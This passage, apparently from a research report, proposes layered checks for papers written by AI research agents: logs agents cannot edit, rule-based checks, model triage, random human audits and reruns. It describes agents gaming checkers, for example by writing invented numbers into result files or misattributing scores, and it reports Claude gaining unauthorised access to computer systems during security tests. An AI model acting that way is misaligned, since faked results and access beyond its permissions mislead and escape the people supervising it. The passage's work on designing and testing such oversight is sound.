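Another weakness of language-model checkers is that authors may be able to influence them through the text itself. Ananya (2026) reports in the Science News article *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that AI reviewers can be misled. The NeurIPS checklist assistant similarly accepted invented answers about papers that had not changed.

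Persuasive writing doesn't affect checks based on fixed rules, but an author can still work around them. The program by Alfaqeeh and colleagues accepts result files that the agent itself wrote, so an agent could save an invented number under a suitable label and receive a certificate. To prevent this, the system that runs the experiments should write the logs, and the agent should not be able to edit them.

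Keeping some checks private would also help, because authors can't tailor a paper to a test they haven't seen. But authors then couldn't use those checks to correct real errors. A reasonable compromise is to give authors the arithmetic checks, where a flag usually has a clear correction, and to reserve some of the log and code checks for the supervisor.

### A layered procedure

No single check meets all four requirements, but a laboratory or journal could combine several:

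1. **Required logs.** The computing system records every run, with its settings and results, where the agent can't change them. A paper without complete records goes back to its author.
2. **Deterministic checks.** Fixed rules recalculate the paper's arithmetic and match its numbers to the logs.
3. **Model triage.** A language model from a different developer examines what the rules couldn't settle and ranks it for human review.
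4. **Random human audits.** People examine a random sample of papers in full, including papers that passed every check.
5. **Selected reruns.** Someone runs the code again for the most important results, the most suspicious ones and a few chosen at random.

Researchers have tested the individual layers to very different degrees.

| Layer | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Required logs | Lee and colleagues required records, but 128 of 135 submissions fell short. Nobody there tested logs that agents couldn't edit. |
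| Deterministic checks | Alfaqeeh and colleagues found 78 of 85 certificates correct, but the program certified only a minority of the numbers. |
| Model triage | Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested it on 129 labelled results. Anthropic used it on millions of transcripts. |
| Random human audits | People have audited samples to evaluate checkers, but there appears to be no test of random audits as a routine way to supervise agents. |
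| Selected reruns | Shen and colleagues reran code from 96 repositories, and Meng and colleagues did so for 60 agent papers. Neither tested how to choose which papers to rerun. |

The largest example of model triage involves transcripts of AI models at work, not papers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

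This shows that triage is feasible for more material than any human team could read. It is weaker evidence about recall, because four known incidents are a very small test. An earlier, narrower search had missed a set of transcripts, including those of the fourth incident, because it didn't detect that the model had internet access in them. Anthropic's staff discovered the gap while preparing transcripts for METR. A model can't rank a case that an earlier step has left out, so some human audits should draw on material that the first stage did not flag.

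Random audits are useful because the required sample hardly grows with the number of papers. If 5% of the papers that pass the other checks have a serious fault, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.95^{\,n}$$

For 60 papers this is about 95%, whether the agents wrote 1,000 papers or 100,000. The calculation assumes that an auditor recognises the fault, which may take a specialist several days. An audit of this size won't find most of the faulty papers, but it can show a supervisor that the other layers are letting errors through, even if authors have learned to pass those layers.

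Reruns are affordable only for some papers. Six of the 15 problems in *Into the Unknown* required a machine with eight high-end graphics cards. Rerunning every study could nearly double the computing bill, while rerunning one study in 20 would add about 5% if the chosen studies were typical.

The deterministic checks could miss the error in the invented image-labelling study, where the agent reported one classifier's scores under the other's name. A language model or a human auditor might notice that the logs list those scores under the other classifier's run. Rerunning the classifier named in the report would probably expose the error if its true scores were clearly different from the reported ones.

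Nobody appears to have tested all five layers together. Researchers could do so by planting known misattributions and omissions in agents' papers, letting the agents revise against the checks they can see, and counting how many errors remain after each layer. They should also record the human hours spent on false alarms, since those hours determine how many papers the same staff can supervise.
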